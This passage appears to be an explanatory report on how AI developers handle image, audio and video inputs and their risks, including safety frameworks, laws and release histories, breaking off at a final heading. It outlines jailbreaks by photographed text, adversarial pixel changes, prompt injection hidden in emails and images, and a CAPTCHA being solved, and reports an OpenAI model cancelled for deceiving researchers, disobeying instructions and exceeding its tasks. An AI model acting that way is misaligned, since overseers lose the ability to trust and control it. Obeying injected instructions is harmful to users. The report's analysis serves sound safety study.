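# How AI developers weigh image, audio and video inputs against the risks they add

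## How models take in images, sound and video, and what can go wrong

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early models took in only text. Since 2023, developers have added photographs, screenshots, speech, recordings and live video. Each kind of data is an *input modality*. Adding one lets a model do jobs that typing handles badly, such as reading a chart or interpreting between two people in conversation, but it also creates new risks. An input's *safety surface* is all the ways it can lead to harm, whether through misuse, error, loss of privacy or effects on the user. Many of these risks arise from how a picture or sound is processed before it reaches the language model.

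### Images

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. To add images, a developer needs a way to turn a picture into vectors of the same length.

Gemma 3, a small Google model, takes in images in a typical way. It is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the process. The model cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. An encoder, a separate network with about 417 million parameters, produces a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A last step converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model requires, and they go into the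 prompt next to the words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in Qwen 2.5 VL, a Chinese model family with a similar design, the patch vectors enter the model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model can interpret the vectors only because the developers first train the encoder to match pictures with text, then train all the parts together on questions about images.

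Models differ in how much of an image each token or patch covers. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each two by two block of visual features into one token. Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, so a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for many of its models, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image needs 1,024 patches.

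The picture doesn't have to be turned into words at any point in this chain, so a filter that scans typed text for forbidden requests can't detect one in a photograph unless the developer adds something that reads the photograph too. Shrinking an image also loses detail. Older Claude models reduce a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819, which can make small print illegible. Both companies also warn of mistakes with rotated images and with counting. Neither company's models receive an image file's metadata, such as the coordinates that a phone may save with a photo, so a model can work out where someone took a picture only from the scene itself or from what the user has told it.

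### Sound

Suppose a woman picks up her phone late at night and asks, "Can I take two more of these?" Her speech is slurred, someone else in the room is prompting her, and a siren passes outside.

A *cascaded voice system* handles her question with three programs in a row. The first transcribes her speech, the second, a text model, writes an answer, and the third reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that "information could be lost across models". Here the text model receives only seven words, without the slurred speech, the accent, the siren, the second voice or any clue to her age. This loss also has a benefit. Because the transcript looks just like a typed question, safeguards built for typed text apply to it without change.

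A *native audio model* processes sound without first transcribing it. Typically, software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and an encoder turns short slices of it into vectors. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a Korean model that uses 25 tokens per second of audio and a small adapter network to bring the vectors to the right width. Gemini uses 32 tokens per second, so if the woman's question lasts three seconds, it becomes 96 tokens, where a transcript would need perhaps eight. The extra tokens carry information that a transcript leaves out. Google lists telling speakers apart, detecting emotion in speech and recognising sounds such as sirens and birdsong among Gemini's abilities. However, Google also compresses the recording and merges its channels into one, which discards most of the evidence about where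 in the room each voice came from.

The native model would work better for the woman with the pills, because it could detect her slurred speech and ask whether she is all right. But it could also use the same audio to guess at her health, origins or mood, which she never asked anyone to do.

Timing also affects which safety checks are possible. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode processed sound within a single model but waited for a silence before it replied. GPT-Live, its successor from July 2026, takes in sound continuously while it speaks and can decide many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. A safety check can no longer hold back a finished answer for inspection, because the user is already hearing it. OpenAI therefore built safeguards that act mid-sentence. They can steer the model to a safer reply, add a safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. GPT-Live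 also hands harder questions to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch). If it passes them as text, the second model doesn't receive the user's tone of voice, much as in the old cascade.

### Video

Models process video as a series of still images with a soundtrack. Google samples one frame per second by default and uses 66 or 258 tokens for each, depending on the resolution setting. With sound and timestamps, each second of video takes roughly 100 or 300 tokens, so a ten-minute clip at the lower setting takes about 60,000. Google's Gemini Team (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5* that training its models to use 66 tokens per frame let them fit about three hours of video instead of one.

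Picture and sound then have to line up. An *omni model* is one model that takes in text, images and audio, and often video. In the one that *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) examines, software cuts the timeline into short chunks and writes them out in order, with the visual tokens of each chunk first and its audio tokens after them:

V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …, V_T, A_T

Time labels align the two streams. In the model described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the labels advance in steps of 160 milliseconds.

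The model receives only sampled frames, so it gets no picture of what happens between them. It gets one frame in thirty from a clip shot at 30 frames per second, and Google warns that fast action can lose detail. Slower events are captured well. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro could recall a one-second visual event from a 46-minute video.

*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a newer method in which the model chooses, for each question, which part of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether as frames, sound or transcript. This method uses up to 88% fewer tokens. It also complicates safety testing, because a clip that proved harmless under one question may yield different frames under another.

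### Which inputs the main models accept in late 2026

Claude accepts the fewest types of input. All current Claude models take text and images and produce text, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Users can dictate to Claude, but Anthropic (2026) counts dictation as text input in the model reports on its Transparency Hub.

OpenAI uses different models for different kinds of input. GPT-6 Astra accepts text and images, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists audio and video as unsupported. GPT-Live handles speech. It launched without video or screen sharing, but people who wanted those could still switch to the older voice modes.

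Google goes furthest in the range of inputs its models accept. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists text, images, audio and video, and according to Google's developer guide, every Gemini model accepts video. Gemini Omni Flash takes the same four inputs and produces video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). Google says Gemma 4, the open-weight successor to Gemma 3, handles text, images and audio. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot remove a type of input from their copies.

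### Four ways an input adds risk

**An image or recording can carry a request that the model would refuse as text.** Suppose a user types a request for help with forging a prescription, and the model declines. The user then writes the same request on paper and uploads a photograph of it. The request now arrives through the image encoder, and a model that learned to refuse typed requests may not treat the two alike. An input made to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse is a *jailbreak*. Some jailbreaks are harder to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that developers often train encoders on one kind of data alone, and that the encoders keep their existing weaknesses when they become part of a larger model. Changes to pixels or sound waves too small for a person to notice can shift the resulting vectors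 and cause errors in everything downstream. Of the 65 studies the paper tabulates, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

**Images and audio can reveal information that text would not.** If someone on a train types "Who is the man sitting opposite me?", the model has no way to identify him. A photograph supplies his face, perhaps a work badge, and the name of the station behind him, although he is not a user of the product and has agreed to nothing. Claude refuses to name people in images, which addresses the most direct version of the question. Voices can identify people too, and a picture of a rash or a recording of a cough contains medical information whether or not anyone meant to share it. A model can also find something in a picture or recording that is not there. An *ungrounded inference* is a conclusion about a person that the image or recording cannot support, such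 as a judgment of intelligence based on a voice. Models can make a related error with medical images, and both Anthropic and OpenAI warn users not to rely on their models to interpret CT scans.

**An input can bring in instructions from a third party.** Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells Claude to forward the user's private messages to an attacker. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against the user's wishes. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker. Images add to the risk because a model that operates a computer often works from screenshots, which can include anything a web page displays. Jain and colleagues describe instructions hidden in images and in audio. The problem is hard to fix partly because the model receives the user's words and the stranger's words as vectors in one sequence,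 and only training teaches it to obey some and not others.

**It can change how the user relates to the model.** A man who lives alone might talk to a voice assistant every evening. It murmurs "mhmm" while he speaks, waits when he pauses and is available at any hour. No single answer breaks any rule, yet after some months he may be calling his friends less. OpenAI calls this emotional reliance. The company tests for it and has begun longer-term monitoring after release. Tests that grade one answer at a time are poorly suited to catching a harm that builds up over weeks.

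Real cases mix these four. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists categories that testers tried before launch, including childlike voices, impersonation, identifying speakers, emotional reliance, scams and distorted audio. The list, which OpenAI presents as partial, has no category for the obvious spoken form of prompt injection, in which commands come from someone other than the user, such as a voice on a nearby television.

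### How developers measure and limit the risk

A *system card* is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls it a "model card", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page collects dozens. The developer runs or commissions the tests and chooses which results to publish, so a card is more like a company's annual report than an outside audit.

Many cards describe *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, usually before release. OpenAI had its own staff and outsiders red-team GPT-Live. They first tested the model before it had any safety training, to get a baseline, then ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved.

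Cards also report scores, and three of these need some care:

- The *refusal rate* is the share of test requests that the model declines. A high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, so the figure means little without the test set.
- The *not-unsafe score* (OpenAI writes it not_unsafe) is the share of answers to a test set that do not break OpenAI's content policy. At 0.82, 18 answers in 100 broke it. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 1. The test sets may also be hard on purpose: OpenAI built its spoken tests for GPT-Live around cases that the previous voice models had handled badly, and it says the results do not reflect failure rates in ordinary use.
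- The *attack success rate* is the share of jailbreak or prompt-injection attempts that work. The number of tries matters a great deal. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 15 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Some developers publish the rate per attempt and others the chance of any success within a set number of attempts, and the two are not comparable.

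Estimating the amount of harm in the world requires *exposure*, the expected number of harmful events, which none of these scores measures. Exposure depends on both how often people use an input and how often its use goes wrong. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. If each of them had one conversation a week and one in 100,000 conversations went badly, there would be 1,500 bad conversations every week. Most test sets are too small to detect a failure rate that low.

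Developers can act on either part of that sum. In a *staged rollout*, they release an input to a small group first and to larger groups later, hoping to find failures while few people can encounter them. Google released its new video mode to early partners and then to developers, with Gemini app users due to get it next, though Doshi and Lučić give no safety reason for that order. *Restricted access* means lasting limits on who may use an input or what they may submit. For instance, parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT Voice, and OpenAI blocks users from submitting CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

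## What developers say decides whether an input ships

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework describing the dangers that would make the company delay a model or add safeguards before release. These frameworks are the closest thing to a public rule for releases. Their thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, and not on whether it takes in text, images or sound.

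### Thresholds for capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" in biology, for example, if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it poses a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. The framework addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

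A new input can still trigger a review. OpenAI applies the framework to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, including "significant new features", if they make its earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards outdated. For example, if OpenAI gave a text model a live camera that let it watch a novice's hands and correct his laboratory technique, the model might move closer to the biology threshold, and OpenAI would have to check. No threshold would apply to the model's ability to read the name badge of everyone in a café.

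Google DeepMind and Anthropic take a similar approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 of which took effect in May 2026, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company compares each new Claude model with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomous research. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds as a common element of twelve developers' policies.

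These thresholds can have large effects. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks, and another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The changes OpenAI described concern monitoring, alignment and security, not inputs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to the 2025 framework. The reported reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra that September didn't involve inputs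 either. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, says the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

### Privacy, impersonation and emotional reliance

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible path to harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

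OpenAI has not said publicly whether each harm from images and voices meets the criteria, but most do not. Face search engines could already identify strangers from photographs in 2021, so that risk is hardly net new. Voice cloning was also in use by then, and a single fraudulent phone call is far less severe than the criteria require.

Emotional reliance is a harder case. If it gravely harmed one in 50,000 of the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week, it would harm 3,000 people, which is enough to count as severe. But it would probably not meet the last criterion, because the harm would build up over months and OpenAI could change the model before then. That criterion makes sense for deciding which dangers need safeguards before anyone is hurt, but under it a slow harm can become very large without ever reaching a threshold.

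OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Of all the risks the framework has covered, persuasion was the most closely related to emotional reliance. The company now handles it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. European rules have since brought part of the subject back. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws, and "harmful manipulation" is one of the document's four risk categories. But OpenAI calls its approach to this category "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of election interference, where investigators can look for networks of accounts. Monitoring is less reassuring for a lonely user, because each of their conversations may look harmless.

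By contrast, Google used *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) to announce a critical level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" over the course of interactions, in high-stakes settings and at severe scale. A persuasive voice might help a model reach that level, but ordinary attachment to an assistant would not. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels in some domains to detect less extreme risks earlier. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment. Google DeepMind leaves risks outside the framework to Google's other safety practices.

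For these everyday harms, developers rely on content policies, red teaming and monitoring, which can lead to changes. For example, early red teaming of GPT-Live led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, while OpenAI found that the model already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. But there is no published pass mark. GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower than its predecessor in one of two tests of emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI released it and has not said what score would have delayed the launch.

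### The GPT-Live decision

GPT-Live is a good test of the capability approach because OpenAI published its reasoning. The decision began with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews launches under the framework. The group makes recommendations, which company leadership can overrule, and a committee of the board oversees the process. GPT-Live can delegate harder questions to GPT-5.5, a stronger model. In the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI reports the group's finding that neither version of GPT-Live, "when operating without delegation", could plausibly be High in any of the three tracked categories.

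The evidence for that finding varies by category. For cyberattacks, OpenAI notes that the voice models cannot run code and have few tools of their own. This is a strong reason, because it is hard to automate an attack without running code. For AI research, OpenAI ran no tests, since the voice models did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on "several intelligence evaluations", which it doesn't name. This argument works only if GPT-5.5 Thinking is itself below High in that category, and OpenAI doesn't state that in the GPT-Live card. Anthropic made the same kind of argument for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but supplied the missing step by reporting that the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached Anthropic's higher thresholds. It also gave both models' scores on a combined capability index (167.93 and 169.12). For biology, the GPT-Live card describes safeguards but gives no separate evidence of what the voice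 models can do alone.

The group also judged the model without delegation, which GPT-Live users get, so its judgment applies to a weaker system than the one on sale. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that approximate the most an attacker could get out of a system, with the best settings and supporting software. OpenAI did run the card's content-safety tests with delegation switched on, but those tests cover subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and personal data, and have no separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

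To bridge this gap, OpenAI argues that delegated work inherits the stronger model's safeguards. That is reasonable as long as the voice model passes on dangerous requests in a recognisable form. But a man might spend twenty minutes asking about a dangerous substance, a little at a time. If the voice model passes on each question as a short query, GPT-5.5 may get a series of ordinary chemistry questions without the conversation that made them suspicious. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how much context the voice model sends with each query. It added automated monitors that can end a call, and measures against repeat abusers. These might catch the man, but OpenAI published no results on how well they work in this domain. Its red teamers tested the models' safety training with such system-level protections turned off.

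A simpler argument, which OpenAI does not make in the card, supports the launch better than any of these. GPT-5.5 is already public, so anyone who wants dangerous help from it can type the question. Adding voice gives an attacker little that is new, unless spoken requests get past safeguards that stop typed ones. The conclusion about catastrophic risk is therefore probably right, even though the published evidence is thin.

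Finally, OpenAI says it will reassess the cybersecurity safeguards before it gives the voice models more tools. Their lack of tools is one of the main reasons behind its current assessment. The promise does not mention inputs, though. Video or screen sharing would let GPT-Live see a user's home or bank account without necessarily adding any tool. OpenAI might treat either one as a significant new feature under its framework, but it has made no specific commitment to do so. Even then, the review would concern weapons, hacking and AI research.

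### Laws that depend on the kind of data

Some laws draw the distinction that the frameworks leave out. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. The ban would therefore cover software that tells a call-centre manager which staff are unhappy based on their tone of voice, but not software that does so based on their typed messages. This means the choice between a cascaded voice system and a native audio model can have legal consequences.

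The ban depends on a system's purpose and use, so a developer may still sell a general voice model that can detect sadness, but a manager who used it on her staff would break the law. Outside work and education, organisations that use emotion recognition generally have to tell the people exposed to it. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act, so an assistant could still notice slurred speech and ask whether the speaker is all right. The Act also bans using biometric data to deduce traits such as a person's race, religion or sexual orientation.

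The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document which kinds of input and output a model handles. It also lists modalities among the things the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk". However, the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, focuses their main risk assessments on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same four categories.

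California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework, but identifying a stranger on a train still falls far below it. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for these risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model that lists the kinds of output the model supports, but they don't have to list the kinds of input.

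Illinois protects the stranger more directly, because its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. A user who photographs a crowded train carriage cannot get written consent from everyone in it, so a feature that matched those faces to names would carry an obvious legal risk. It is less clear whether the law covers the vectors a general image encoder produces if nobody uses them to identify anyone.

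### Reported debates about faces

In July 2023, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that OpenAI had a version of ChatGPT that could analyse images, and that the public could not use it yet partly because it could name people. Blind people were already testing image descriptions through the app Be My Eyes. OpenAI was worried about privacy, about laws in Illinois and Europe that require consent for the use of biometric data, and about how the model might describe a person's gender or emotional state. These worries led the company to restrict descriptions of faces, which some blind users wanted so that they could recognise people more as sighted people do, without asking permission.

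In this case, accessibility and privacy conflicted directly, and OpenAI resolved the conflict by limiting one use of an input while continuing to develop the rest. Its current framework would not have required that choice.

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a feature, known internally as "Name Tag", that would let wearers of its camera glasses identify people. According to the report, Meta had considered offering it first at a conference for blind people. An internal document from 2025 also described the political climate in the United States as favourable for a launch, because groups likely to object would be busy with other matters. The leaked document may reflect one team's view and not the company's final reasons. Still, it shows that someone at Meta considered how much opposition the launch was likely to meet, a factor no developer would put in a safety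 framework.

### Competition, cost and silence

The frameworks address competition, but only narrowly. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the wording of OpenAI's framework is more restrictive. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it rigorously confirms the release, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admits the change and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These clauses apply to catastrophic risks. A company that wants to match a rival's voice assistant needs no such exception, because there is no threshold for voice.

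Outside observers think competition has a wider influence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On April 9, when there was still no card, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute attributed falling safety standards to pressure to be first, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said companies were releasing models too quickly in a "competitive rush". That motive is the critics' interpretation, but the delay meant that people outside Google were using one of the most widely capable models of its day, with image, audio and video input, before they could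 read how Google had tested it.

Developers publish even less about cost. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of training and research adds roughly 20% to the computing work it monitors. That figure does not cover voice calls, where safety checks must run throughout the conversation, and OpenAI gives no comparable number for GPT-Live. Paying users get the larger GPT-Live-1 by default and free users get GPT-Live-1 mini, but OpenAI does not explain why in the card.

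Developers have not published reasons for some decisions. Anthropic does not explain in its model reports why Claude lacks native audio and video input. Its published thresholds do not explain it either, since they concern weapons and autonomous research. The absence of those inputs is therefore not evidence that Anthropic weighed their risks and decided against them.

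## How image, voice and live video inputs were released

The safety frameworks set no threshold for pictures or voices, so the launches are the best record of how developers handle a new input. OpenAI's launches are the most fully documented. The company released image input in 2023, a native audio model and live video in 2024, and a voice model that listens while it talks in 2026. Each time it withheld something, though not always from the same people or for the reasons it gave most prominently.

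### GPT-4 with vision

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. The model could take images as input from the start, but the company launched it in March 2023 with text input only. The launch post, *GPT-4*, describes image input as a research preview that OpenAI was working with a single partner to prepare for wider use.

That partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Its employees had begun testing in early February, according to *Be My Eyes*, OpenAI's profile of the company. The new product, Be My AI, lets a user take a photograph, get a written description and ask questions about it. Blind users were a sensible first group because they are among the people who gain most from image descriptions, and they could still call a human volunteer when the model failed. Be My Eyes also had a business interest in the pilot. Its chief executive,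 Michael Buckley, called the technology "an enormous commercial opportunity".

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI between March and early August, and that by September there were 16,000 testers. They asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.6 each. Joe Lonergan, writing about the release for an Irish website, gives a much higher figure of five or six uses a day per user. He may be counting only people who were active on a given day.

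The larger group could reveal much rarer problems. Suppose one description in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake. At 1.6 descriptions per tester per day, 200 testers would see about one such mistake a month, while 16,000 testers would see two or three a day.

The testers found mistakes and worried about how confidently the model made them. One said it "very confidently" listed an item that was not on the menu. For Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, the model listed buttons that his remote control did not have. OpenAI reports that errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the pilot, and that the model got better at reading text in images, but it gives no error rates. Complaints from blind testers also probably undercount mistakes, because testers may never find out about some of them, such as a shirt described as the wrong colour.

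Be My Eyes responded partly by warning users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. It also kept the button that connects users to a volunteer.

### The dispute over faces

Testers also wanted to know what people looked like, including their relatives and themselves. By July 2023 the app had stopped telling Mosen about faces, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

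In September the restriction became tighter. David Redmond, who used the app to describe his own photographs, found that it had gone from blurring faces to rejecting any picture that contained one. Users argued bitterly about the change in Facebook groups. On 18 September Be My Eyes published a statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), in which it sided with its users. The company said it was asking for descriptions of faces, not for the ability to identify anyone.

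The next morning Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, he confirmed only that the feature was working. In a podcast interview summarised by Lonergan, the company's founder said Be My Eyes had got around the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois. The company's help page, *Using Be My AI*, attributes the blurring of faces there to the state's biometric privacy law.

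This is one of the few changes in this history with a fairly clear cause. The law was the obstacle, since the model is unlikely to have become safer between Monday and Tuesday, and it described faces no more accurately in Ohio than in Illinois.

Describing people without identifying them was harder than the statement suggested. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said the model mainly recognised public figures and could name only one member of the company's staff, its chief executive, Sam Altman. But Redmond reported that the app had once given him someone's name without being asked. In the system card, published a week after the dispute, OpenAI said it was still designing ways for Be My AI to describe faces without naming people.

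### The developer alpha and general release

A pilot with blind users is good at finding errors that arise in good-faith use but less likely to find misuse, because people who want help with tasks such as finding the shampoo have little reason to attack the model. OpenAI learned more about misuse from its second group of early users, more than a thousand people who took part in a developer alpha over three months. It sampled their traffic from July and August to see how they used the model to identify people, get medical advice and break CAPTCHAs.

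A fifth of the prompts sampled from the alpha asked for a general explanation or description, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?". Even a casual question of this kind can be a request to identify a stranger. The sample also included requests for diagnoses, questions about taking medication, and images of children. OpenAI doesn't report how common each of these was.

OpenAI says it used the findings to refine its tests, the model and the surrounding system. Before release, it trained the model to refuse to name people in images, state sensitive traits such as race, or make ungrounded inferences. It also added a program that reads text in uploaded pictures and runs it through a content filter. This covers text, such as a photographed note, that a filter for typed text would miss.

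General release began on 25 September 2023, about six months after the text version. ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers got image input over two weeks, and OpenAI promised it to developers and other groups "soon after". OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) explains that releasing tools gradually lets the company improve them and refine its safeguards, and that this matters more for voice and vision.

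In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's first voice feature, a cascaded system that users had to switch on in their settings. OpenAI limited the feature's output more than its input. The company's speech program could imitate a real person's voice from a few seconds of recording, so OpenAI offered users only five voices, all made with actors, citing the risk of fraud and impersonation.

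Be My Eyes opened its own product to all iPhone users that week. By then more than 19,000 people had tested it, according to Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023). The company released it in batches of 10,000, and Android users had to wait until December. Buckley's reason for the batches, as Lonergan reports it, was to avoid overloading the servers, though from outside they look like a cautious staged rollout.

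### The same model in Bing

Microsoft offered image input to the public while OpenAI was still holding it back from ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and used GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot. Windows Central's *Visual Search in Bing Chat is rolling out* reports that Microsoft tested image input with a small group for about a month before widening access. Some testers had not signed up. For Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, the feature appeared in his version of Bing without notice.

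On 18 July, Microsoft announced in *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023) that "anyone" could now upload images to Bing Chat. ChatGPT users could not upload images until almost ten weeks later. Google had added image search to Bard, its chatbot at the time, a week before Microsoft's announcement, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Now Supports Visual Search* (2023).

So it's hard to argue that OpenAI and Microsoft considered GPT-4's image input too dangerous for the public that summer. But the two products handled pictures of people differently. Bing blurred faces before the model received the picture, and told users it had. OpenAI relied on training ChatGPT to refuse certain questions, a less blunt approach. Its users had said they valued being able to discuss pictures that happened to have someone in the background, such as a person on TV while they were trying to work out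 the remote control. The extra weeks may have gone partly into making that possible, but OpenAI doesn't say so in its announcement.

Blurring faces also did not address other risks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, got the image tool to solve a CAPTCHA, and its output included a remark that CAPTCHAs exist to keep out bots like itself.

### GPT-4o's voice and live video

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and respond to live video. The public got text and image input straight away, but not the new voice mode. OpenAI wrote in *Hello GPT-4o* that audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and that it would spend the coming weeks and months working on infrastructure, usability and safety. AI News reported at the time that a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers would test the voice mode within weeks, and that selected partners would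 get audio and video through the API, which lets developers build on OpenAI's models.

The dates suggest that safety was at least part of the reason for the delay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), outside red teamers worked on the model from early March until late June, more than a month after OpenAI showed the voice mode on stage. When OpenAI published the card on 8 August, it had released Advanced Voice Mode only as a limited alpha. Wider access followed in September, about four months after the demonstration.

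In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate program that checks the model's speech as it is produced and blocks the output if the voice isn't an approved one. It also trained the model to refuse to identify people from their voices. For the alpha, it told the model not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

OpenAI took longer to release live video, which launched on 12 December 2024, nearly seven months after the demonstration. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT gets screensharing and real-time video analysis, rivaling Gemini 2* reports that Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got video and screen sharing first, with Enterprise and education customers due to follow in January. Neither feature was available in the European Union, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein.

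The published safety work explains this longer wait less well. Red teamers had already used video in the iPhone app by late June, and in the card, OpenAI says it found no additional risks in GPT-4o's text and vision abilities beyond those it had described for earlier GPT-4 models. But a live camera raises problems that a single photograph doesn't, since it can sweep across a room of people who never agreed to appear. OpenAI may have spent the autumn working on those problems, and it may also have been waiting for enough computing capacity.

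Marketing at least helped to set the final date. Live video arrived on the sixth day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily announcements, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT adds eyes to its voice*. Google had shown Gemini 2.0 Flash handling streamed audio and video only a day earlier. Simon Willison admired both in *OpenAI*, a short blog post from that week. He pointed his phone at his chickens and told ChatGPT their names, and later in the conversation it could tell which was which. A model that can do this with chickens could probably do it with people, so privacy depends much more on what OpenAI trains it to refuse than on what it can see.

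Google also worked with a service for blind people, but later in the process. At its 2025 developer conference, it announced a pilot with Aira, a visual interpreting service, to build an AI interpreter. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) describes a plan to combine Aira's data and experience with Google DeepMind's models. Be My Eyes had tested image input for months before ChatGPT users got it, while the Aira pilot came months after Google had shown live video in public. The pilot could therefore improve a later product, but it had no part in the decision to show the first one.

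### GPT-Live

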